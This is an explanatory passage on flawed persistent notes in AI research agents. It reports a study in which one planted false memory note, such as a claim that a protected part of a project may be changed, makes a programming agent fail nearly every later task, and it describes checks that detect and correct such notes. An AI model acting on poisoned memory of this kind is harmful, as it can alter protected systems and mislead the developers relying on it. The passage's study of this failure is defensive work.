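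Clearing an agent's chat history does not remove flaws in the files or notes it keeps. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StateWise* by planting one wrong note in a programming agent's memory, such as a statement that a protected part of a project was open to changes. They then gave the agent sequences of four tasks, clearing the chat history and resetting the workspace between tasks but keeping the notes. On the last three tasks, agents with a correct note succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for agents with the wrong note.

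Deleting the suspect note isn't enough if the agent needs the information. In a separate set of 150 tasks, agents got 80.7 percent right with a correct note, 38.7 percent with a wrong one and 45.3 percent with none. Reminding agents with a wrong note to check for current information raised their score only to 42.0 percent.

Peng and colleagues' own method raised it to 93.3 percent. Their software changes or removes one note at a time to see whether the agent's next planned action changes. If it does, the software checks that note against the actual system or asks the developer, and saves the correction. A lab could borrow the first step by deleting "cracked dry samples are sensor faults" from an agent's notes to see whether it plans a different experiment. The second step is harder in research because a lab can't look up why a coating cracks the way a program can look up whether a file is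 protected.

In the battery project, a fresh agent given the whole workspace would inherit the exclusion rule in the analysis code. It would be better to give the agent the original question and the raw evidence that an outside reviewer would get, but no notes or analysis code. The agent would then see that half the dry samples cracked.

Even this doesn't guarantee a new idea, because the moisture suggestion itself came from a language model. If a fresh copy of that model outputs moisture as the cause 70 percent of the time, four independent copies will all do so 24 percent of the time, and if the rate is 95 percent, all four will do so 81 percent of the time. Using a different model may help if it doesn't have the same tendency.

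The lab could also tell some copies to pick a different approach from the current one. Fork-and-flush gave this instruction to two of the four fresh agents in each later round. They won 46 percent of 178 rounds, about what chance would give, so the instruction made no measurable difference to which branch scored best. SAGE enforces the difference instead. After it drops a hypothesis, it compares each new proposal with the old one and requires another if the two are too similar. For the battery team, such a check would reject "humidity during storage" as another name for moisture and require new proposals until the model gave them something else to test.
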